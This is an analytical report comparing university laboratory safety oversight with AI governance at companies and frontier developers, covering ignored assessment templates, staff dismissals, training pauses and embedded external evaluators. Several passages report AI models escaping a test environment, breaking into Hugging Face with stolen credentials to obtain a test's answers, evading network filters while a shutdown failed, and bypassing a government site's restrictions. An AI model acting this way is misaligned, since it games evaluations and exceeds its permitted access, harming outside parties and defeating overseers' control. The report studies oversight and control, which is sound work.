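The governance team seems to have done its job well. It wrote templates with step-by-step instructions, trained people, answered their questions and checked their progress. Project teams still largely ignored the assessment templates. In the project meetings the governance team joined, RAI came up once, in passing, and everyone treated it as a small risk compared with missing a client's deadline.

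One data scientist filling in a system design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. She completed only the part about where the data came from, because it helped with her task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them mandatory. One team filled them in afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

After several project meetings, Nahar and colleagues asked a data scientist what responsible AI (RAI) concerns the project might raise. The data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". They suspect, though they acknowledge this is a guess, that people had learned from news stories to think of RAI as a matter of race and gender, and so overlooked risks to privacy or safety. The data scientist may even have been right, but the paper does not describe the project in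 enough detail to judge.

Visiting researchers put the question to the data scientist, so the quick denial cannot have been a response to the governance team's low standing. Data scientists also did only the minimum when their own managers told them to complete RAI tasks. If they had been discounting governance staff because of rank, a manager's request should have produced more careful work. This suggests that people with rank can get the paperwork completed, but without much thought.

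The case also suggests that the approach of Eastern's health physicists, who won cooperation by spending time in the laboratories, may not always work. This governance team gave people personal help too, but the data scientists remained uninterested. This may be because the health physicists took chores away from researchers, while the governance team brought them new ones. Nahar and colleagues then tested whether vivid stories of harm would hold people's attention better than ordinary ones.

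Nahar and colleagues observed for twenty-two hours, far less time than Huising spent with Eastern's safety staff. They saw only meetings and working sessions, so they would have missed a conversation about privacy over lunch or a quiet correction to the code. They were not allowed to record, so they relied on notes, which may reflect what they expected to hear. They had heard similar stories from colleagues at other organisations, but they warn against generalising from one site. Three of the seven authors also worked on the review of 161 studies, so the two publications are not entirely independent.

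### Somebody else's job

Other departments can be just as reluctant to take on compliance work. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain whose organisations used AI in their main business. Ten described departments that worked in isolation and communicated poorly. Compliance teams were often cut off from daily operations, which limited what they could enforce. Some departments did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially the documentation, and thought another department should handle it. They saw it as administration that distracted from their real goals.

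This resembles the professors' complaints about paperwork, but the sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks. It included people in marketing, customer support, data analysis and cybersecurity, but no machine-learning engineers, and no one gave compliance as their main function. The interviews are evidence of what some ordinary departments think of compliance work, but much weaker evidence of what people who build models think.

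In some cases technical staff saw a problem and leaders set it aside. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that reducing a model's bias could reduce profits in sectors such as insurance. Analysts presented the options, and senior leaders chose according to their financial targets. Other participants had noticed bias but kept quiet because they expected resistance or leaders had dismissed the issue before. These people are more like the engineers who warned NASA's managers than like professors who ignore a safety officer.

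Participants also described people who took compliance seriously for the wrong reason. Company bonuses often depended on getting a certificate, which gave employees an incentive to do the minimum or even lie. Some outside auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report, and two of the 15 participants said auditors faced financial pressure to approve. Employees who make their records look better for an audit, like the factory workers who tidied up for a tour, see the auditor as a threat. They care a great deal about the auditor's opinion but may leave the hazard in place.

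For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six public agencies. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility had considerable authority there and could veto projects. Project teams consulted these units at set moments, such as when starting a project or using a new kind of data, and often had to revise the project's scope several times before getting approval.

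The officials often described this relationship as adversarial. Some admitted to "self-censorship", cutting a project down before the compliance unit saw it. They disliked the overseers but could not ignore them. Schmitz and colleagues do not report whether the cuts removed real dangers or useful features. Officials whose teams included governance staff from the start reported more successful projects and smoother oversight. That fits the evidence from laboratories, but six people are too few to show that including governance staff early caused the success. All six were recruited through a course that one of the researchers coordinated. Only one knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI in particular.

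At a small company, engineers may have nobody to be in an adversarial relationship with. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a startup whose AI governance officer had been working alone to translate legal requirements into technical language. After a workshop brought colleagues into the work, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with improving the product for time and resources. Contempt is an unlikely explanation for their answer, because they had just helped with governance.

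Technical testers also face organisational resistance and inertia, which *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) lists among the limits on red teaming of generative AI. Red teaming is skilled technical work, so a lack of technical credibility cannot be the only reason companies resist hearing about failures.

### Denial, dispute and delegation

At Eastern, professors who ignored findings denied that the findings mattered, disputed them or delegated the repair. AI companies provide examples of denial and delegation, but these only loosely resemble what happened in the laboratories.

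The data scientist who saw no concerns is the clearest case of denial. But a professor at Eastern had an inspector's report listing particular faults, while the data scientist had only an open question about what might go wrong, before anyone had found a problem. Overlooking a harm one has to imagine is easier, and takes less arrogance, than denying a blocked corridor. Governance templates usually ask a team to assess itself, so a team that doesn't look for problems will have no findings to ignore.

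That may also be why these studies describe so little dispute. A professor could write a long email arguing that a reported problem wasn't one, but an engineer who thinks a template is pointless can leave it blank. The German officials come closest to dispute, since they negotiated with compliance units over the scope of their projects, but they were bargaining for approval and could not simply reject the units' view.

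Companies also delegate compliance differently from laboratories. Professors handed findings to a student or laboratory manager and forgot about them, while company departments leave compliance to a separate team whose job it is. This can be reasonable, since a marketing department probably shouldn't be interpreting the European AI Act. It becomes a problem when the compliance team doesn't know how the system works and the people who do know think somebody else is checking it.

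The larger difference is how much power the person being overseen has. Unlike a tenured professor, a product engineer has a manager, a deadline and usually a colleague who could take over the work. In these respects the engineer is more like the company truck drivers under pressure to deliver on time.

Workload and rank would call for different responses. If engineers skip reviews because they are busy, two more days before a launch should help, even if the request still comes from a junior compliance employee. If the reason is that they don't respect that employee, they would spend the extra days on the product. The startup and the client deadlines in Nahar and colleagues' study point towards workload. But none of these studies varied one cause while holding the other constant, and the two are linked in practice because a low-ranking employee is less able to get a deadline moved.

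### The missing frontier developers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that use AI in products or in their own operations. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the developers that researchers still need to study. They also say researchers have neglected legal teams, policy staff, compliance officers and executives. Most of the studies they reviewed did not focus on generative AI, so even the better-established findings may not apply to it.

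Leading research scientists at frontier developers might behave more like professors than product engineers do. They have rare skills, rivals would like to hire them, and their work is hard for an outsider to judge. But they also work for companies with managers and launch dates, and some joined because they worry about the dangers of AI. The laboratory evidence is a weak basis for predicting which of these factors would matter most.

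No published study seems to have watched such scientists deal with governance staff. The nearest ones had other aims:

- *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 with current and former research scientists at frontier companies, among others. The interviewers asked about deployment decisions, but their subject was the automation of AI research.
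- Ahmed and others published an ethnography of the AI safety community in 2024. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it, they observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, not companies.
- *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. IBM had an AI ethics board, but the interviewers did not directly assess how well it covered the risks of agents.

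These interviews at least show that scientists and developers will talk to outsiders, but embedded evaluators could see more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses pilot assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which examined how the companies manage the risks of using AI in their own work. An embedded evaluator could also record what happens when a compliance employee objects to a training run, though that was not the purpose of the pilots.

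The companies' own reporting channels could provide another source of evidence. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report suspected violations of its policy, promises to protect them from retaliation and gives the board quarterly updates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment from December 2025, gave one framework 25% for "speak-up culture" because its policy on raising concerns guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. A count of staff reports and their outcomes would be the closest equivalent to a university's inspection records.

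Anthropic has published one small piece of this kind, an October 2024 review of the first year of its policy, in which it found four shortfalls. It had finished one round of model tests three days late and had replaced some of the tests that the policy named. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin. The company judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It then rewrote the policy, extending the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

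Readers could see this as a developer loosening a rule it had broken or correcting a rule that made its tests worse. Either way, the account doesn't show whether researchers discounted governance staff, because it leaves out who noticed that the tests were late, whether that person objected, and what the researchers running the tests replied.

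## At frontier AI developers, do researchers or executives override oversight?

In the disputes that have become public, executives have bypassed or rushed safety checks, and the people who objected were mostly technical staff. In 2026 some of the field's most senior scientists also called for more caution, unlike the eminent professor who ignores the safety office. But they could worry about dangerous AI and still ignore a compliance officer, and there is far less public evidence about how they treat compliance staff.

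### GPT-4 in India and the launch of GPT-4o

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review major models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an early, unreleased version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that a small trial had included results from an early GPT-4, and that the board had approved the trial only afterwards. OpenAI replied in general terms that it was proud of its safety record.

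Microsoft ran the test without the board's review, so the board had no chance to object, and nobody has shown that Microsoft overruled an objection. The case is closer to the CDC's anthrax exposure, where nobody senior had approved a plan, than to a PI who ignores an inspector's report. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test, in which case the board shares the blame.

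The dispute over GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was more clearly about time. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date set by its leaders, who had planned the launch party before testers knew whether the model was safe. The complaints came from technical staff on the safety team. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests were sufficient but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

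Arguments like this were apparently common at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until that autumn, often had to settle disputes between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher who left for Anthropic that year, said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Murati and Leike were both technical, so a perceived lack of AI knowledge was probably not why the safety researchers had trouble persuading people. NASA's engineers faced a similar problem before the Challenger launch.

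The written rules have since become stricter. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must also reduce the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to accept their advisers' recommendations.

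Companies also have less control over their launch dates. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 and offer it in restricted tiers. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. No official had such a role when OpenAI set the date for GPT-4o.

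### The July letter

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and reached the internet. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

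On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of several AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, especially if AI systems begin to design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

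The statement had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). About three-quarters worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

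This is good evidence that some eminent AI scientists do not see safety as a distraction from their work. It is weaker evidence that they will defy an employer, because the signatories addressed their request to the government, and some of them were the employers. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously. Some presumably wanted to avoid attention from strangers online, but others may have thought their managers would mind.

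The letter also doesn't show how its signatories respond to requests from compliance staff. Eastern's chemists took safety seriously but still looked down on the safety officers. An AI researcher could likewise sign a letter about losing control of AI and then ignore a request for missing documentation.

An earlier letter in 2026 challenged employers more directly. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

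### Researchers press their employers

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that by October a small group of elite researchers had extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading developers. Their skills are so scarce that companies had offered the most sought-after pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

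Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. One person close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

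OpenAI replied that it welcomed internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how fast that was advancing. This could well be true, since its models had just broken into another company's servers. Curi's sources also said that executives were adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape regulation they now thought inevitable. The researchers may therefore have pushed for positions the company would have taken anyway, and people who say they changed its mind have an interest in saying so.

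Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several colleagues endorsed his concerns while still working there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

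*OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) summarizes interviews Axios held in November with more than 20 people familiar with internal discussions at the two companies. Some experts believed people could keep control of much more capable AI, while others wanted companies to stop training new models for now. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and promised not to speed up training until Anthropic was confident enough in its models' safety. Both companies nevertheless kept developing more powerful systems.

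### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety or on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Afterwards, OpenAI had let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the reasons that the three say they heard:

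| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee reports hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation | How he communicated with METR |
| Balesni | Helped investigate the attack | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
| Wang | Safety staff; coined "pacing" as a term for slowing AI development | Accessing an executive's email |

Korbak said talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni, who also worked on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang said she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

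OpenAI said it had investigated the three safety researchers it fired and found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called this a breach of trust and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. A research leader, whom the company did not name, wrote to staff that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. The message also said that OpenAI strongly agreed with the three employees' recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside researchers.

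Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company has not published the evidence, although an employer may have good reasons to keep a personnel matter private. Wang had signed the July letter, but so had OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, so signing it can hardly have been the offence. The timing looks bad for the company, though the internal investigation may have ended when it did by coincidence. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two other critics, Koch (2026) points out that Brockman had, two days earlier, signed an accord committing OpenAI to work with an outside evaluator.

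The two accounts also have opposite implications for compliance staff. If OpenAI is right, it enforced an internal rule against skilled and well-connected researchers, something universities have rarely managed to do with professors. If the researchers are right, executives used that rule to punish people for helping an outside investigation. It would help to know whether OpenAI has kept other employees who mishandled similar information for reasons unrelated to safety.

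The three warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, although there is no measure of how many people at OpenAI have gone quiet. Students who depend on their PI for money face a similar fear. According to Silicon UK, OpenAI had also fired two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, one of them from a team working on the control of future AI systems. Employees who remember that case may be careful about whom they talk to, even if both sets of dismissals were fair.

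Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong, since Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself, but it is closer to the truth for incidents that no victim notices.

### Who stopped the training runs

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its most capable models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

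OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the framework's Critical level for hacking. The company said its new security measures had brought great cost and delays to its research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the company to pause training. Neither account identifies anyone who proposed or opposed the pause.

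The August pause shows that OpenAI would accept a costly delay when its leaders were alarmed, but not that a worried employee could have gotten one if the leaders had been unwilling. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the decision came from an independent authority like the one NASA set up after losing the space shuttle Columbia.

The trigger came on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the company's network filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

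OpenAI had announced a rule for such cases a month before. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who should stop the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If the September alert was of this kind, the run continued for about two hours too long. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed the automatic shutdown had worked, been unable to stop the run, or not thought the matter urgent. OpenAI would need to fix different things in each case, and only the last would involve setting a warning aside.

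After that, the company suspended training, evaluation and the use of its most capable models with tools, and decided never to resume training the model involved. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the suspension lasted until 1 October. An automated monitor and an unnamed employee had stopped one run, and the company then stopped many more. The process worked in the end, though an inspector at Eastern would have recorded the failed shutdown as a serious finding.

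### How a company differs from a university

Most professors who run laboratories at a university like Eastern have tenure, and serious disciplinary cases there are rare. OpenAI, by contrast, dismissed three researchers in a day. Frontier developers therefore have the power to make a researcher follow a rule, and an oversight officer with an executive's support should have much less trouble enforcing one than a safety coordinator facing a professor with a prestigious chair.

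The same hierarchy weakens the officer's position when an executive is the problem. A professor who ignores the safety office mostly affects one laboratory and has no authority over the others. When an AI company's leaders move a launch earlier, every team testing the model has to work to the new date. A company may therefore be better than a university at correcting researchers but worse at correcting the people in charge.

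Some researchers have bargaining power that partly makes up for their lack of tenure. Like professors with large grants, they bring in something the organisation needs and could take it elsewhere. At Eastern, this seems to have helped a few professors avoid oversight. In the best-known cases at AI developers in 2026, researchers used it to demand more caution. But a researcher who wants to skip a safety review has the same bargaining power, and would be unlikely to publish an open letter about it. The October reports are therefore better evidence of how researchers campaign than of how they treat daily reviews.

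This power also depends on the labour market and on how much an employer will tolerate, because AI researchers lack the tenure that protects a professor whom the administration dislikes. A sought-after researcher who leaves can find another job quickly, but no longer sees the first company's records or attends the meetings where it makes decisions.

The people at risk also differ. Sangji and the student at Texas Tech were hurt in the laboratories where they worked, but OpenAI's models broke into at least two outside companies, and in June one agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site. The Australian authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records. A researcher who never meets the people affected has fewer chances to notice a near miss, and those people can't raise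 it at a group meeting.

However, outsiders harmed by an AI incident can have more power than a graduate student burned in a lab. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and the Senate opened an investigation. Incidents now also interrupt research at the company that causes them. The researchers Evans and Silbey watched were most careful when their own experiments were also at risk. An escaped model that halts everyone's training runs for eleven days may likewise make AI researchers more careful, including those who care little about Hugging Face.

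### Do legal and policy staff get the same hearing?

Technical safety researchers have clearly been heard in public and, by several accounts, inside their companies. Some have influenced decisions that policy staff would normally make, such as which state bills OpenAI supports. Curi does not report what the policy staff wanted. They may have lost the argument to the researchers, or welcomed their help in persuading executives.

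The clearest public case of a policy executive objecting to a company's plans is ambiguous. OpenAI fired its vice-president for product policy early in 2026 after she had opposed plans to allow erotic content in ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Her objection may have had nothing to do with the dismissal. Even if it was the reason, her case would not show that policy staff fare worse than technical researchers, three of whom also lost their jobs that year and said it was because of their safety work.

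Nobody has published a comparable account of a lawyer or internal auditor at a frontier developer whose warning about a model went unheeded. The lack of accounts is hard to interpret because researchers at these companies can often argue about safety on social media, while a lawyer who discussed legal advice there would breach a professional duty, and auditors report to managers or the board. If a general counsel persuaded a chief executive to postpone a launch, the public would probably hear only that the model was not ready.

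## What have AI developers tried, and which remedies have evidence behind them?

In an experiment with 29 AI practitioners, those who read vivid stories of harm spent twice as long looking for problems in their own systems as those who read ordinary stories. No other remedy at AI companies seems to have had a comparable test. In 2026 the leading developers let outside evaluators into their offices, added reviews before release and came under new laws. It is too early to tell whether researchers now act on more safety findings.

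### Stories about one's own system

Nahar and colleagues had watched data scientists ignore a governance team's careful templates, so they tried to make the same kind of form harder to skim. Their tool used a language model to turn a practitioner's description of a system into short stories about people the system might hurt. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift then breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

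A single prompt tended to produce bland stories about race or gender, which practitioners had learned to dismiss. The tool therefore prompted the model for less typical versions, kept the most unusual ones and revised them until they were detailed and severe. The researchers had the same language model rate the results, after checking a sample of its ratings against a person's. Its ratings may still be too high because it was rating its own stories. It rated 78% of the tool's stories as surprising, compared with 35% of those from a single prompt. It rated slightly fewer of them as relevant (89% against 98%), because some were too dramatic to believe.

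People who volunteer for a study of responsible AI usually care about it already, so Nahar and colleagues advertised their study as one about evaluating machine-learning models and used a questionnaire to screen out many of the enthusiasts. Each participant completed two sections of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment form for a project of their own, thinking aloud. Everyone did the first section without stories, and for the second the researchers randomly gave each person either two vivid stories or two ordinary ones of similar length.

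| Stories in the second section | Minutes, first section | Minutes, second section | Harms listed, first section | Harms listed, second section | New kinds of harm in second section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Vivid | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The paper's introduction gives a tenfold difference in time, but these averages differ by a factor of two. The people who got vivid stories had also been quicker in the first section, though adjusting for this did not remove the difference.

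Participants spent some of the extra time reading. They could ask for up to three more stories, and one spent 31 minutes going through five. The new kinds of harm they listed are better evidence, although the tool deliberately varied the harms in its vivid stories, so some participants may have listed what they had just read about. Even that would be better than the response of one participant who read ordinary stories and asked, "So can I just copy and paste it."

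One participant, who worked on code generation and did not believe in responsible AI, spent two minutes on the first section and listed nothing. They called the vivid stories very implausible, but then conceded that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English. The five participants who already championed responsible AI needed no such prompting, and the type of story made little difference to them.

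The session took about an hour, with a researcher present. Two months later Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read vivid stories described changes such as stricter data labelling or expert review, while the three who had read ordinary ones mostly described what they intended to do. Nobody checked these accounts, and people who had changed something were probably more likely to reply. Vivid stories may also have little effect once repetition makes them less surprising.

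Evans and Silbey's observations of a laboratory offer some support, since its members were most careful about hazards that also threatened their own experiments. A story about one's own product may similarly make a distant harm feel closer. But the safety course that improved undergraduates' attitudes did not change their behaviour.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the discounting of compliance staff, because no compliance employee took part. Practitioners paid more attention when the material changed, which suggests that dull, general forms cause some of the indifference governance staff encounter. A company could test whether the attention lasts by giving vivid stories to a random half of its product teams, then counting the harms each team fixed before launch.

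### A workshop at a startup

The governance officer in *Engaged AI Governance* gave colleagues some control over how to follow the rules. The officer, who is also one of the paper's two authors, reduced the relevant parts of the EU AI Act to 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight colleagues spent 90 minutes working out how to meet them, the most time the startup's leaders thought it could spare.

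The group placed each requirement on a chart of impact against effort. Requirements that helped users or developers scored well. For example, customers often described errors incompletely, so the engineers already wanted to record what their AI system did, and the same records would satisfy the Act. Technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance fell in the corner labelled "Money Pit", and developers said the documentation had "negligible" value beyond compliance.

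After the workshop, one participant wrote that governance seemed less like a "necessary evil". But seven of the eight still thought it competed with product improvements for time and resources. The survey was run by a colleague who could not promise them anonymity. The company was also an unusually willing test case, since it already held two international management certificates and had chosen to prepare for rules that did not yet apply to its products.

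Eastern's coordinators also settled their rule for sink disposal by consulting the people who had to follow it. Neither case had a comparison group. The startup's chart shows a limit of this approach, because outsiders need exactly the documents that the developers valued least. Developers will probably keep good logs because logs help them fix errors, but they need some other reason to maintain a file that only an auditor will read.

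The paper reports eight weeks of follow-up on three of the resulting changes. A more convincing test would compare this team's documentation after a year with that of a similar team that received the same 14 requirements by email.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on procedures that an evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot check, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Apollo has a financial interest in this argument because it sells embedded evaluation, but the attack did come from models under internal testing.

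Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, that the six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

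Sam Altman had promised the same kind of access at OpenAI in September. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The three arrangements with the most detailed public terms differ as follows:

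| Arrangement | Team and length | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools; Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues | Anthropic cannot veto a report, but can require redactions in preset categories such as customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
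| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on models used only inside the company |

All three evaluators can tell the public how the restrictions affected their work. METR can say whether it thinks a redaction by Anthropic was justified. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its own limits an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because the Hugging Face attack involved such a model.

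*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that outsiders could exploit, but for a finding about how managers treated a warning, it would mainly protect the company.

The two companies differ most on conversations with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments,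 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this condition from Apollo's announcement. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A compliance employee whose objection went unanswered might still hesitate to talk, particularly after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says it was over how he communicated with METR.

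Huising's study of health physicists is the closest evidence for putting evaluators inside a company, because the physicists learned things on regular visits that an annual inspector missed. But they also won cooperation by helping with chores such as carrying waste and moving refrigerators. At OpenAI, Goodfire has the most similar role, since its staff will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Assessors who help with a company's work may therefore be the most useful but also the least independent.

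METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. This is closer to an inspection, and it could produce a direct count of the hazards that a company's own staff overlooked, which the laboratory studies lack.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. This is a serious objection to relying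 on METR alone, but a weaker one to having METR there, since a company that expelled its evaluators would have to explain why.

Money raises a similar difficulty. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. A firm that invests that much in working with a developer might find it awkward to publish a damning report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

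Outside evaluation has already informed the public. In November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development, and NPR reports that the assessment prompted alarm and calls for regulation. This reaction doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic changed how they work.

The evaluators at both companies are also mostly technical specialists, so researchers have little reason to dismiss them as people who don't understand the work. Their success would therefore be almost no evidence of how the same researchers treat a lawyer or a compliance officer. Internal compliance staff could benefit from a report they can cite to the board, but they could also lose influence if researchers start to treat the evaluators' opinion as the only one that counts.

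To show that having evaluators present works, a developer could publish how many problems they found that its own staff had missed, how many of those it fixed, and how long the fixes took. It could also put evaluators on some training runs and not on others, and compare how quickly teams in the two groups responded to monitoring alarms.

### Reviews before release and internal audit

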